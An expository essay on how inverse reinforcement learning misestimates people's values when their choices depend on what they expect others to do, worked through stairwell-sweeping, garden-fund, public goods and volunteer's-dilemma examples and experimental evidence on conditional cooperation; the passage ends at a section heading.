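# Biases in inverse reinforcement learning when the observed people act strategically

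## Reading values from choices, alone and in company

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods that use people's behaviour to infer what they want. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns a high score under a given reward function, which assigns numerical scores to situations and actions. IRL instead searches for a reward function that would make recorded behaviour optimal or nearly so. Engineers use it to teach machines skills that are easier to demonstrate than to specify, and some researchers, most prominently Stuart Russell, have proposed it as a way for AI systems to learn human values. The basic methods treat the person as acting alone, but people seldom do, and much of their behaviour depends on what they expect from others.

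A resident who swept a shared stairwell every week, then stopped when a new neighbour began sweeping it, may still care a good deal about cleanliness. A system that has only her recent record, in which she never sweeps, infers that she does not. Suppose a clean stairwell is worth 5 to her each week, the effort of sweeping subtracts 2, and one sweep is enough. If the neighbour sweeps, she gets 5 by staying in and 3 by sweeping as well. If the neighbour does not, she gets 0 by staying in and 3 by sweeping, so she sweeps. Her values are the same in both cases, and only her expectation of what the neighbour will do differs.

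### Choices as evidence

Long before machine learning, economists treated choices as evidence of preferences, an approach called revealed preference. Beck (2024) recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that Paul Samuelson began the programme in 1938, hoping to rid economics of utility, which nobody could measure. Later work instead linked choices back to utility. Houthakker showed in 1950 that if a shopper's choices meet certain consistency conditions, some utility function yields demand that meets them too, and in 1967 Afriat showed how to construct utility functions from a finite set of choices. Economists now fit a utility function to observed choices and use it to predict choices in new situations, and IRL follows the same two steps.

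Inferring people's values from their choices can go wrong when the observer misjudges what they believe. In Beck's example, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi believing it is avocado cream, and an observer who infers that she likes wasabi will predict her next meal badly. Models of consumer choice usually assume that shoppers know what they are buying, which is acceptable in a supermarket. It is much less acceptable to assume that people know what someone else is about to do. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, takes games as the most vivid demonstration that economists cannot do without unobservable states of mind.

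### The IRL problem and the noisy-choice rule

IRL extends this to choices made over time. Its usual setting is the Markov decision process, which *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (2023) defines by a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a car in an AI Alignment Forum essay on the problems caused by a mistaken model of a person. The states are the car's possible locations and orientations, the actions are the signals to the steering wheel and the brake, and the transition probabilities describe how the car moves. The observer knows every part of the process except the reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement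 learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defined the problem as extracting the reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

An action's value includes whatever it leads to, so it is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting well from the next state s′ onwards:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Nobody picks the best action every time. Most IRL methods therefore assume a noisy-choice rule, in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value:

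$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))}$$

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 every action is equally likely. If one of two actions is better by a single unit of value, the person takes it about 73 per cent of the time at β = 1 and more than 99 per cent of the time at β = 5. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the field by Bergerson (2021), calls such a person Boltzmann-rational, the usual term, and describes maximum-entropy IRL, which applies the exponential form to whole sequences of actions. The learner looks for the reward function under which the recorded actions are most probable. A Bayesian learner also multiplies those probabilities by a prior, which describes how plausible different reward functions seemed beforehand.

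Suppose β = 1 in the stairwell example. When the neighbour sweeps, the resident gets 3 from sweeping too and 5 from not sweeping, so under the rule she sweeps about 12 per cent of the time. A naive learner models her as deciding alone, with sweeping worth v − 2 and not sweeping worth 0, where v is the value she puts on a clean stairwell. From the 12 per cent rate, it infers that v = 0. It would infer this whatever v really was, because she enjoys v whether or not she joins in, so v doesn't affect her decision.

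The noise term does not fix this, because it represents random errors and the resident's reaction to her neighbour is systematic. Steinhardt and Evans worked through a comparable failure involving only one person. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last. After six days of waiting, a learner that modelled her as optimal apart from noise inferred with high confidence that the task mattered less to her than the effort of doing it. When she finished on the ninth day, the estimate returned roughly to where it had started, since the only remaining explanation was that her behaviour was very noisy. A second learner, whose model allowed that she might give extra weight to the present, never inferred with confidence that she did not care about the task. When a model of a person omits a cause of their behaviour, the learner has to attribute the effects to other parts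 of the model, in this example first to the reward and then to the noise.

### What game theory adds

A best response is the action that serves a person best, given what the others do. The resident's best response is to stay in if the neighbour sweeps and to sweep if the neighbour does not. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the rest, so nobody gains by changing strategy alone. If both neighbours value a clean stairwell at 5 and pay 2 to sweep it, there are two equilibria in which neither randomises, and in each of these one neighbour sweeps and the other does not. The two neighbours therefore leave opposite records despite having identical values, and a learner that scored each record separately would infer that their values were very different.

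Bergerson lists several limits of Nash equilibrium, including that it assumes unwavering rationality and mutual knowledge, and that it offers no way to choose between equilibria when a game has several, as in the stairwell example. Less demanding alternatives include quantal response equilibrium, in which people make mistakes and expect others to make them too.

Sweeping is a case of strategic substitutes, because the resident does less when the neighbour does more. Actions are strategic complements when a person does more because others do more. Going to a tenants' meeting is an example if the meeting needs a quorum to decide anything, because a tenant who expects few others to come has little reason to go. A learner that ignores other people can therefore overestimate or underestimate how much someone cares.

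Much of the experimental evidence on how people react to one another comes from the linear public goods game. Each member i of a group of n people receives an endowment E and decides how much of it, g_i, to pay into a common pot. The payoff is

$$\pi_i = E - g_i + \mu \sum_{j=1}^{n} g_j$$

where μ, the return that every member gets from each unit in the pot, lies between 1/n and 1. With four people, 20 tokens each and μ = 0.4, a token in the pot costs its giver 1 and returns 0.4, a loss of 0.6. The group as a whole receives 1.6. If everyone gives everything, each ends with 32, against 20 if nobody gives. A person who keeps all 20 tokens while the other three give theirs ends with 44, and the three givers with 24 each.

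Someone who wants only money does best by giving nothing in a single round of this game, because each token given loses them 0.6 whatever the others give. In the stairwell example, the resident reacts to her neighbour because a second sweep is wasted, which would be true for anyone. The payoffs in the public goods game provide no such reason to react to others. A conditional cooperator, who contributes more when others do, must therefore be responding to something beyond the money of that round, such as a sense of fairness, a misunderstanding of the rules or, where the game repeats, the hope of influencing what others do next.

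In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two people each earn 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 4 and a lone cooperator 1. Adding one to each payoff gives the smallest version of the public goods game, in which two people each hold 3 tokens, give all or nothing, and face a μ of two thirds. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, uses the dilemma to argue that choices made inside a game cannot define its payoffs. He is responding to the game theorist Ken Binmore, who holds that a payoff is larger by definition if the player chooses the action that brings it. Lehtinen objects that an observer sees only equilibrium play, and that players choose between strategies, not among all the outcomes. Both players would choose mutual cooperation over mutual defection if they could, but the game does not offer that choice.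 Binmore tries to avoid this problem by asking what each player would do if they knew the other's move in advance. Lehtinen answers that this is a different situation, with one decision-maker instead of two.

For someone trying to estimate values, the disagreement is smaller than it looks. On either view, the record of a game lacks some comparisons, and Binmore's hypothetical questions describe the extra data an observer would want. Human error provides a little of that data. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022) points out that in games where a leader moves first and a follower responds, a boundedly rational follower sometimes takes an inferior action. An observer can then estimate what that action is worth to the follower, which would not be possible if the follower never erred.

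### Other people as a fixed environment

Single-agent IRL has only one place to put other people, namely the transition probabilities. They become something like the weather. If the neighbour sweeps nine weeks in ten, the learner's model contains a floor that is usually clean by the end of the week. This is an improvement on leaving the neighbour out altogether, and it may predict the resident well for as long as the neighbour carries on as before. What the learner recovers, however, is an average. Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014), in *Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example*, wrote it out for two players:

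$$\bar r(s,a_1) = \sum_{a_2} r(s,a_1,a_2)\,\pi_2(a_2 \mid s)$$

Here r is player 1's true reward, which depends on both players' actions, and π₂ gives the probability of each of player 2's actions. In the stairwell, sweeping has an average reward of 3 and not sweeping has an average of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the learned reward favours not sweeping by 1.5. When the neighbour moves out, the true reward is 3 for sweeping and 0 for not sweeping, but the learned reward still favours not sweeping. The general reason, given in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019), is that each agent's optimal policy depends on the other agents' policies, so an equilibrium has to replace the optimality used in the single-agent problem.

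Lin and colleagues also compared a single-agent learner with a multi-agent method on a simulated zero-sum game, in which two players contested a ball on a grid of 20 squares and each followed an equilibrium strategy. The task was to recover player A's rewards and so find the squares where A scores. Although the single-agent learner was given both players' complete policies, and thus the exact probabilities of moving between positions, its estimates were clearly worse than the multi-agent method's. In a version of the game with shots at goal, they tended to be far from the true rewards.

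The comparison favored the multi-agent method because the simulated players followed exactly the equilibrium that the method assumes. Averaging over the opponent's actions cannot fully explain the single-agent learner's worse results, because it also did worse in the simpler version, where the reward depended only on the state of the game and there was nothing to average. The multi-agent method also used more information, since it required both A's and the opponent's play to be optimal. Lin and colleagues only speculate that the single-agent approach misses information contained in the equilibrium.

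In all these cases the learner only observes. The resident stops sweeping because of the neighbour, and would have stopped even if nobody had kept a record. Suppose instead that the building's manager installs a system that assigns cleaning to whoever seems to mind dirt the most. A resident who knows this has a reason to leave the stairs alone even when the neighbour is away, and her behaviour now reflects what she expects the system to do. Online shopping can involve both situations. In *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, the platform sees what shoppers buy at different prices but knows little about their utilities. Shoppers who suspect that today's purchases affect tomorrow's prices may buy less than they otherwise would. A learner can model people's strategy towards one another without affecting it, but when people act strategically towards the learner, improving its model can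 change the behaviour it was built to explain.

### Inverse game theory and multi-agent IRL

Economists and engineers came to this problem separately. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues, 2025) traces the economic line from revealed preference to the econometrics of games, and then to work that infers bidders' valuations from online auctions. In the econometrics of games, Bresnahan and Reiss (1991) and Bajari, Hong and Ryan (2010) studied how to estimate games from players' decisions. The name "inverse game theory" is recent; *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) lists model estimation, inverse optimisation and computational rationalisation among the older names. According to *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds* (2024), the engineering line begins with Kalman's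 work on inferring the cost function behind a control system. It runs through Ng and Russell to a first multi-agent method by Natarajan and colleagues in 2010, which, as Lin and colleagues note, neither dealt with competing agents nor used a game-theoretic model. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell introduced equilibrium for games played once, and Yu, Song and Ermon used a softened equilibrium for games that unfold over many states. The two lines now share the task of finding utilities that make the observed joint actions consistent with an equilibrium, which *Inverse Learning in $2\times2$ Games* (2026) describes as a reversal of ordinary game theory.

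Finding payoffs that make the observed behaviour a Nash equilibrium has a trivial solution. If every outcome is worth nothing to everyone, no player can gain by deviating, so any behaviour is a Nash equilibrium. Goktas and colleagues use the common remedy of fixing the form of the payoffs in advance and estimating only a few parameters. They choose the parameters that minimise the sum of what each player could have gained by deviating alone. Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026) minimise the same kind of quantity in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*. They report that, in simulated competition between firms, their method stays accurate on noisy and inconsistent data that lead an established method to degenerate estimates.

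Estimated values can still be wrong when people would gain little by deviating under them. Goktas and colleagues generated 500 artificial markets in which buyers value each good at a constant rate per unit, and tried to recover the buyers' budgets and tastes. Under the estimated parameters, buyers and sellers could gain about 0.01 on average by deviating, where budgets ran from 0 to 10. But the estimates came close to the true parameters in only 12 per cent of the markets.

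## How estimates go wrong when others are ignored

### Free-riding hides value

The resident in the stairwell either sweeps or stays in, which gives a learner little to measure. Where people choose how much to contribute, the size of the error follows from a short calculation. Suppose several neighbours pay into a fund for a shared garden. One of them has wealth w, gives g, and expects the others to give G between them. Her utility is

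$$u = w - g + \theta \ln(g + G)$$

where θ measures how much she values the garden, and the logarithm makes each further unit in the fund worth less than the one before. One more unit costs her 1 and adds θ/(g + G) to her enjoyment, so she gives until the fund reaches θ. If the others have already brought it that far, she gives nothing:

$$g^* = \max(0,\ \theta - G)$$

*Sequential Provision of Public Goods* (Varian, 1990) derives the general form of this rule for two people whose utility is linear in private spending. Each person tops up the fund to the level they would have paid for alone, so they give one unit less for every unit they expect the other to give.

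Suppose four neighbours each have θ = 12, so each would give 12 if no one else gave. Together they bring the fund to 12, and if they split it evenly, each gives 3. A naive learner assumes that each neighbour is the only giver, so it infers θ = 3, a quarter of the true value. With six such neighbours it would infer 2, and with twelve it would infer 1.

The even split is an assumption. Varian notes that when tastes are identical, the equilibrium fixes only the total, which can be divided in any way. One neighbour might pay all 12 while the others pay nothing, which would give readings of 12, 0, 0 and 0. Whatever the division, the four readings add up to 12. In real data, this would appear as one person's estimate rising by as much as the estimates for the others in the group fall in total.

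The neighbours would all be better off with a bigger fund. In 1954, Paul Samuelson set out the condition for the best total. Hammond's *The Economist as Social Physician* recounts that Samuelson separated private goods, which one person consumes at another's expense, from collective goods, which many people enjoy at once. The best total for a collective good is the one at which individual valuations of an extra unit add up to its cost. In the garden that means 4 × 12/T = 1, so T = 48. At the actual total of 12, an extra unit would cost 1 and bring the group 4, but nobody pays for it. A learner that mistook the fund for one household's joint decision would infer a combined θ of 12 instead of 48.

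Samuelson also saw that people can hide how much they value a collective good in the hope that others will pay for it. Groves and Ledyard (1977) responded with a decentralised method for finding the best level of the good even when everyone is free to pursue their own interest. In the garden example, the gifts understate people's values even though nobody hides anything.

The estimates get worse when the neighbours value the garden differently. If their θ values are 12, 10 and 8, the first neighbour pays 12 and the other two pay nothing, because the fund already exceeds what either would have bought alone. The naive estimates of θ are then 12, 0 and 0, so the second and third neighbours look indifferent to the garden even though they value it nearly as much as the first does. If the first neighbour moves away, the second starts paying 10, and her estimated θ jumps from 0 to 10 that week.

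An outside grant has a similar effect. If the council puts 6 into the fund of the four identical neighbours, they need to give only 6 more, so each gift drops from 3 to 1.5 and the naive estimate halves. *Public Goods*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, shows that a single contributor cuts her giving by the full amount of public money if she pays its whole cost in tax, or if her utility is linear in private spending, as in the neighbours' case.

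A learner that recorded G could correct much of this error. For anyone who gives, θ = g + G, so the learner would recover θ = 12 for each of the four givers. For anyone who gives nothing, it would learn only that θ is at most G, so the two non-givers could have any θ between 0 and 12.

### When one neighbour gives first

Estimates can still go wrong when they account for what others give, if people can influence those amounts. If two neighbours with θ of 12 and 10 choose at the same time, the keener one pays 12 and the other pays nothing. If the keener one goes first and pays 12, her utility (leaving out her wealth) is 12 ln 12 − 12, about 17.8. If she goes first and pays nothing, the other neighbour pays 10, and her utility is 12 ln 10, about 27.6. She therefore pays nothing, and the naive estimates of θ become 0 for the neighbour who cares more and 10 for the one who cares less. By Varian's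 calculation, a keener first mover pays only if the other's θ is below 1/e (about 37 per cent) of her own, which here means below 4.4.

Accounting for the neighbour's gift does not correct this estimate. The fund holds 10, and she gave nothing. Someone with θ above 10 who took that fund as fixed would have added to it, so the learner infers that her θ is at most 10, when it is 12. But a small gift from her would not have increased the fund, because the neighbour, who gives after her, would have given that much less.

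Other kinds of choice also mislead observers. Varian shows that if the two people bid for the right to go first, the one who values the good less always bids more. In the example, the less keen neighbour would pay up to 11.8 and the keener one only 9.8, because going first lets each free-ride on the other, and free-riding on the keener neighbour is worth more. An observer who assumed that a higher bid meant more interest in the garden would rank the two in the wrong order.

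Varian also considers small subsidies. Suppose two neighbours with θ = 12 each pay 6 into a fund, and one offers to refund 1 per cent of whatever the other gives. The other now wants a fund of 12/0.99, or about 12.1, and ends up paying for all of it, while the first pays only 0.12 in refunds. A learner that ignored the interaction would conclude that a 1 per cent discount had doubled one person's giving, and would infer that this person was extraordinarily sensitive to price.

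### Income, taxes and crowding out

In the garden fund, a giver's wealth has no effect on her gift, which is convenient but implausible. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, analysed a more general model and found that it has exactly one Nash equilibrium under weak assumptions. The usual version of the model assumes that people with more money want more of both the public good and private goods.

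Three people with incomes of 70, 50 and 30 can give to a fund for a public good. They have identical tastes, and each puts a weight of 0.5 on the logarithm of her private spending and 0.5 on the logarithm of the fund. Alone, each would give half her income. When each takes the others' gifts into account, they give 30, 10 and 0. The fund then holds 40 and the two givers keep 40 each, as their equal weights require. The third keeps all her income because it is less than the fund already holds. A naive learner that takes the share of income each person gives as her weight on the public good estimates weights of 0.43, 0.20 and 0, instead of 0.5 for all three.

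Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, review this literature and prove the general result behind the example. Among people with the same preferences, everyone who contributes ends up with the same private consumption, even if their incomes differ. They give all their income above that level to the fund, so differences between their gifts reflect differences in income, and the richest person looks the most public-spirited.

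If 10 is then moved from the richest person to the second, both have 60. Each gives 20, the fund still holds 40, and everyone's private spending is unchanged. Economists call this result neutrality, which Warr established in 1983 and Bergstrom, Blume and Varian extended. It holds when the money moves only among contributors and nobody loses more than she was giving. The learner's estimates change from 0.43 and 0.20 to 0.33 for both, as if the transfer had altered both people's values. The recipient also gives her entire windfall to the fund, where someone deciding alone would have given half, so in a data set she would look remarkably generous with unexpected money.

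Taxation works the same way. If the government takes 5 from each of the two contributors and puts the 10 into the fund, each cuts her gift from 20 to 15 and the total stays at 40, which is complete crowding out. A naive learner that compared the gifts with after-tax incomes would lower its estimate from 0.33 to 0.27, and might infer that public spending had reduced people's concern for the good.

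There are good reasons to doubt that this theory describes actual givers. Andreoni (1988) showed in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* that, in the model, the share of people who contribute falls to zero as the economy grows. He concluded that the model has little, if any, predictive power for charity. Bernheim (1986) found "untenable implications" in the assumption that people care about their own gifts only for what these add to the total. Other work keeps the approach but finds that the result doesn't always hold. Barbieri and Malueg show that when people have private information, crowding out can be less than, equal to or more than one-for-one. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* finds that neutrality fails once givers take account of their effect on the relative prices of private goods.

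Andreoni's own remedy, in later papers that Faias and colleagues discuss, was to add a "warm glow", a benefit that people get from the act of giving. If people feel a warm glow, a learner that corrects for others' gifts can make its estimate worse. Suppose a neighbour gives 3 while others give 9. If she cares only about the total, her θ is 12 and the naive estimate of 3 is far too low. If she cares only about her own gift, with utility w − g + θ ln g, the naive estimate is exactly right, and a learner that added back the others' 9 would overestimate her θ by a factor of four. The same record of gifts fits both accounts and every mixture of the two, so experiments are needed to find out how far people offset one another's gifts.

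### Self-interest that looks like altruism

Free-riding makes people seem to care less than they do. Repetition can make people who care only about money seem generous. Suppose a learner watches the earlier public goods game, with four players, 20 tokens each and μ = 0.4, and all four give everything. If a player gives weight λ to each other player's payoff relative to her own, the 0.4 that a token brings each of the other three can make up for the 0.6 she loses. Giving pays in a single round when

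$$-0.6 + \lambda \times 3 \times 0.4 \ge 0, \quad \text{that is, when } \lambda \ge 0.5$$

A learner that treats each round as separate therefore infers an altruism weight of at least 0.5 for everyone. This threshold depends on how the weight is scaled. It is 1.5 in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025), which divides the weight by the number of other people.

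Now let the players meet again and again, with no fixed last round. Each cares only about her own money, and each gives everything until somebody fails to, after which all of them give nothing for good. A player who keeps giving earns 32 a round, while one who stops earns 44 once and 20 from then on. With a discount factor γ, giving is the better choice if

$$\frac{32}{1-\gamma} \ \ge\ 44 + \frac{20\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

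which simplifies to γ ≥ 0.5. The discount factor can also stand for the chance of another round, so among players who don't otherwise discount the future, even odds of meeting again are enough. An entirely selfish group then produces the same record as a group of altruists.

The size of the gifts doesn't help, because the threshold is the same at any common level of giving. If all four give 10 tokens instead of 20, each earns 26, a defector earns 32 once, and the threshold is again 0.5. Giving nothing is also an equilibrium, so a patient selfish group could settle on any common gift from 0 to 20. The threshold does depend on how severely the others respond to a defection. If they stop giving for only two rounds and then resume, the discount factor has to be at least 0.62, and if they stop for a single round, no discount factor below 1 is high enough.

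Concern for others and concern for the future can also share the work. A player with weight λ gains 12 by defecting, but the other three lose 8 each. In each later round she loses 12 and so does everyone else. For λ up to 0.5, she keeps giving if

$$\gamma \ \ge\ \frac{1 - 2\lambda}{2 + \lambda}$$

Under this condition, the patience she needs is 0.5 when λ = 0, about 0.22 when λ = 0.25, and zero when λ = 0.5. A record of steady contributions is consistent with every combination of λ and patience that meets the condition.

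The two explanations predict different behavior when something breaks the pattern. If the experimenter announces a last round, selfish players keep their tokens in that round because they have no future cooperation to preserve. If everyone knows the number of rounds from the start, backward induction leads selfish players to keep their tokens in every round. Players with λ above 0.5 would give throughout. After a defection, the selfish group stops giving altogether, and a learner that interprets each round separately would have to conclude that four altruists had suddenly stopped caring about one another. Changing partners every round should also end cooperation among selfish players, provided that nobody carries a reputation from one group to the next.

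Without such a break, good predictions are not evidence that the learner has the right explanation. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that infers she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly 99 per cent of the time. In the repeated game, a learner that mistakes patience for altruism can predict every round correctly as long as nobody defects. The error matters once someone uses the learned values elsewhere, for instance to predict what the same people will give to strangers.

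Mutual aid outside the laboratory may have this structure. *The sustainability of contribution norms with income dynamics* (2025) models voluntary transfers as a repeated game, preceded by a stage in which a government sets a proportional income tax. By the logic of the public goods game, a tax that narrows income gaps also means that people lose less if their neighbours stop helping them. Transfers could then shrink even if people cared about one another as much as before, and for a different reason from the crowding out in the garden fund.

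### Frequencies reflect the game

The stairwell is a small case of what game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. Everyone in a group of n people receives a benefit b if at least one of them volunteers, and each volunteer pays a cost c. Besides the equilibria in which one particular person does the work, there is one in which everybody volunteers with the same probability p. People randomise only if both choices are worth the same to them. Volunteering brings b − c for certain. Holding back brings b unless all the others hold back too, so

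$$b - c = b\left[1 - (1-p)^{n-1}\right], \quad \text{which gives } (1-p)^{n-1} = \frac{c}{b}$$

When b = 10 and c = 2, each person volunteers 80 per cent of the time in a group of two and 33 per cent of the time in a group of five.

As in the stairwell, a naive learner using the noisy-choice rule with β = 1 weighs b − c against 0. It infers a benefit of

$$\hat b = c + \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The table gives the results for several group sizes. The true benefit is 10 throughout.

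| People in the group | Rate of volunteering | Chance that nobody volunteers | Benefit the naive learner infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 0.08 | 0.18 | −0.4 |

In the group of twenty, the learner infers that people would rather nobody did the job. Comparing estimates across group sizes can reveal this error. If the same people seem to value an outcome less when more of them could bring it about, group size is probably biasing the estimate.

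Telling the learner how often the others volunteer is not enough to fix this. In both the group of two and the group of five, the chance that nobody else steps forward is 0.2, so volunteering gains 0.2b and costs 2. But if the learner keeps the noisy-choice rule with β = 1, it now infers a benefit of 16.9 from the pair and 6.5 from the group of five. Under that rule, a volunteering rate of 80 per cent implies a clear preference for volunteering, and a rate of 33 per cent implies a preference against it. In the equilibrium people are indifferent, so these rates do not reflect the strength of any preference. A learner needs both the right account of what others do and a model of randomness that fits the equilibrium.

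The frequencies may not even depend on the values of the person who produces them. Suppose two people have benefits b₁ and b₂ and the same cost of 2. The first is willing to randomise only if the second volunteers at a rate of 1 − 2/b₁, and the second only if the first volunteers at a rate of 1 − 2/b₂, so each person's rate depends on the other's payoffs. If b₁ = 10 and b₂ = 4, the first person volunteers 50 per cent of the time and the second 80 per cent. The naive learner infers benefits of 2 and 3.4, which puts them in the wrong order. If b₁ then doubles to 20, the first person's rate stays at 50 per cent while the second's rises to 90 per cent, and the learner wrongly infers that the second person's values have changed.

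This extreme prediction depends on exact indifference. In a quantal response equilibrium, which allows for mistakes, a person's own payoffs do affect how often she volunteers.

### Which way the error goes

A single formula covers most of these cases. Suppose that an action a brings a person the benefit θB(a, A), where A is what she expects from others, and that a little more of it costs her c. She may also expect the others to change what they do by r for each unit she adds. Write B_a for the extra benefit from a little more of her own action and B_A for the extra benefit from a little more of theirs. If she acts at all, she goes on until θ[B_a(a, A) + r B_A(a, A)] = c. The naive learner sets A and r to zero and solves θ̂ B_a(a, 0) = c for its estimate θ̂. Dividing one by the other gives

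$$\frac{\hat\theta}{\theta} = \frac{B_a(a,A) + r\,B_A(a,A)}{B_a(a,0)}$$

The estimate is too low when other people reduce what she gains by doing a little more, and too high when they increase it. With four equal givers in the garden, r is 0 and the ratio is (1/12)/(1/3), or a quarter. For the neighbour who moves first, r is −1 over the range where the other would make up whatever she doesn't give. The two terms in the numerator then cancel, so she gives nothing. In the repeated game, giving now keeps the others giving later, which acts like a positive r. The learner in that game holds the value of money fixed, so the excess appears in its estimate of λ.

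Strategic complements produce overestimates even when people interact only once. Suppose two people work on a joint project. Each gets a benefit of θa(1 + A/4), where a is their own effort and A is the other's, and effort costs a²/2. Someone working alone chooses a = θ. Two partners with θ = 2 each choose 4, because each one's effort makes the other's more productive, so the naive learner estimates θ as 4, twice its true value. When one partner leaves, the other's effort drops to 2, which an observer unaware of the partnership would mistake for a loss of interest in the work.

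A learner that gets everything else right can still go wrong if it ignores how people expect others to react. If every garden giver with θ = 12 expects the others to add half a unit for each unit she adds, the fund grows to 18, and a learner that records the total G but assumes no reaction infers θ = 18. Cornes and Sandler showed in 1985 that such positive expectations raise total giving above the Nash level. Faias and colleagues regard these assumptions as arbitrary, which is fair if modelers merely adjust the expected reaction r until the model fits. But the order of moves or the prospect of meeting again can give people a reason to expect a reaction.

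The rule applies only when the learner estimates a single unknown value. When it estimates several at once, an error in one can push the others either way. The influence of other people can also change direction within one situation. If a tenants' meeting needs three people and attending is a chore, a tenant has no reason to go if they expect one other person to come, good reason if they expect two, and no reason again if they expect four.

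Random behaviour can make the naive estimate too high even when the other person's presence reduces what an action gains, which should make the estimate too low. In a two-person volunteer's dilemma with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 0.1, the other person's presence greatly reduces the gain from volunteering. Each person still volunteers 95 per cent of the time, and applying the noisy-choice rule with β = 1 to that rate gives an estimated benefit of 3.0 instead of 2.

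In the formula, A is the amount the person expects the others to give, which may differ from what they actually give. Suppose that each of the four neighbours with θ = 12 wrongly believes that the other three will give a total of 6. Each then gives 6, and the fund reaches 24. The naive learner estimates θ as 6, half the true value. A learner that assumes equilibrium adds the 18 that the others actually gave and estimates θ as 24, twice the true value. To recover 12, it would need the 6 that each neighbour expected from the others, which the record of gifts does not contain.

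## Measuring what people expect of others and how they respond

One of the garden neighbours gives 3. Under the rule from the last section, she gives θ minus what she expects from the others, so an observer who knows her expectation can recover θ by adding it to her gift. If she expects nothing from them, θ is 3. If she expects 5, θ is 8, and if she expects 9, θ is 12. A longer record doesn't help distinguish these cases, because she gives 3 every week in all three as long as her expectation stays the same.

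Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, showed how general this problem is. When people choose without knowing the outcome, their choices usually fit many combinations of preferences and expectations. One of his illustrations is the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a split of some money and a responder either accepts it or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence of a preference for fairness. Manski imagines selfish proposers, who want only their own money, and fair ones, who maximise the product of the two payoffs. He then gives each kind three possible beliefs about how the chance of acceptance rises with the offer. With 10 dollars to divide, they would offer these amounts:

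| Proposer's belief about acceptance | Offer if selfish | Offer if fair |
|---|---|---|
| Even odds at an offer of 0, certain from 5 | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| No chance at 0, certain from 5 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| No chance at 0, certain only at 10 | 5.00 | 6.67 |

Four of the six offer half, and two of those four are selfish.

Economists usually avoid this problem by assuming that people's expectations are correct, as in equilibrium models. Manski finds this assumption implausible in most settings, because people trying to learn the true odds have limited data and face the same inference problems that economists often fail to solve. A wrong assumption about expectations can also lead to wrong conclusions about what people care about. If young people ignore their own ability when they judge what schooling will earn them, a researcher who assumes that they consider it may conclude that they don't care about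 earnings.

Manski's remedy is to ask people to state their expectations as probabilities. Experimenters can also ask people what they would do if they knew what the others had done.

### A contribution for every case

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, used the four-player public goods game from the earlier examples. Each player first decided how many tokens to give. She then filled in a table stating how many she would give for each whole-number average the other three might give, from 0 to 20. This is a variant of the strategy method.

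To make both decisions count, the roll of a four-sided die selected one member of each group. The other three contributed the amounts they had chosen in the ordinary decision, and the selected member contributed the amount her table specified for their average. If the three gave 4, 6 and 8, and her entry for an average of 6 was 5, the pot held 23. Each entry applied to a known average, so her table did not depend on what she expected the others to give. Players also knew that the game would be played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation, and a selfish player who understood the rules would have entered zero for all 21 averages.

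Of the 44 students who took part in Zurich, 13 entered only zeros. Another 22 were conditional cooperators, whose entries rose with the average. Only four of them matched it exactly, and most of the other 18 gave somewhat less. Only 11.9 per cent of the conditional cooperators' entries were above the average. Six students had hump-shaped tables, in which the entries roughly matched the average up to about 10 tokens and then declined. The last three students fitted none of these patterns.

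Tables like these show how contributions can fall without any change in values. Suppose that three players each give 80 per cent of the other group members' average contribution in the previous round, while a fourth never gives anything. If the three start at 10 tokens, they give 5.3 in the second round, 2.8 in the third and 1.5 in the fourth. A naive learner would infer that they were losing interest in the common good, although each follows the same rule throughout. Fischbacher and colleagues tentatively proposed that this kind of process explains why contributions decline in almost all repeated public goods experiments.

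The 13 students whose tables contained only zeros still gave 2.0 tokens on average in the ordinary decision. Fischbacher and colleagues note that a selfish player might give something in the hope that the selected member would respond, but she would lose tokens even if the selected member matched the average of the three exactly. One more token from her raises that average by only a third of a token, so she gets back 0.4 × 1⅓, or about 0.53 tokens. Some of these students may have misjudged the game or cared about something that the table didn't capture.

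The method also cannot show whether three gifts of 10 would have the same effect as gifts of 0, 10 and 20, because the table records responses only to the average. Filling in 21 boxes may suggest to participants that their answers ought to vary. When the experimenters asked for the table again in a questionnaire afterwards, the answers were almost identical, but that shows stability only over a single session. *Conditional cooperation* (2023) notes that a shorter game can sort people into types with three questions. But three answers give much less information about how steeply someone responds.

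### How common each type is

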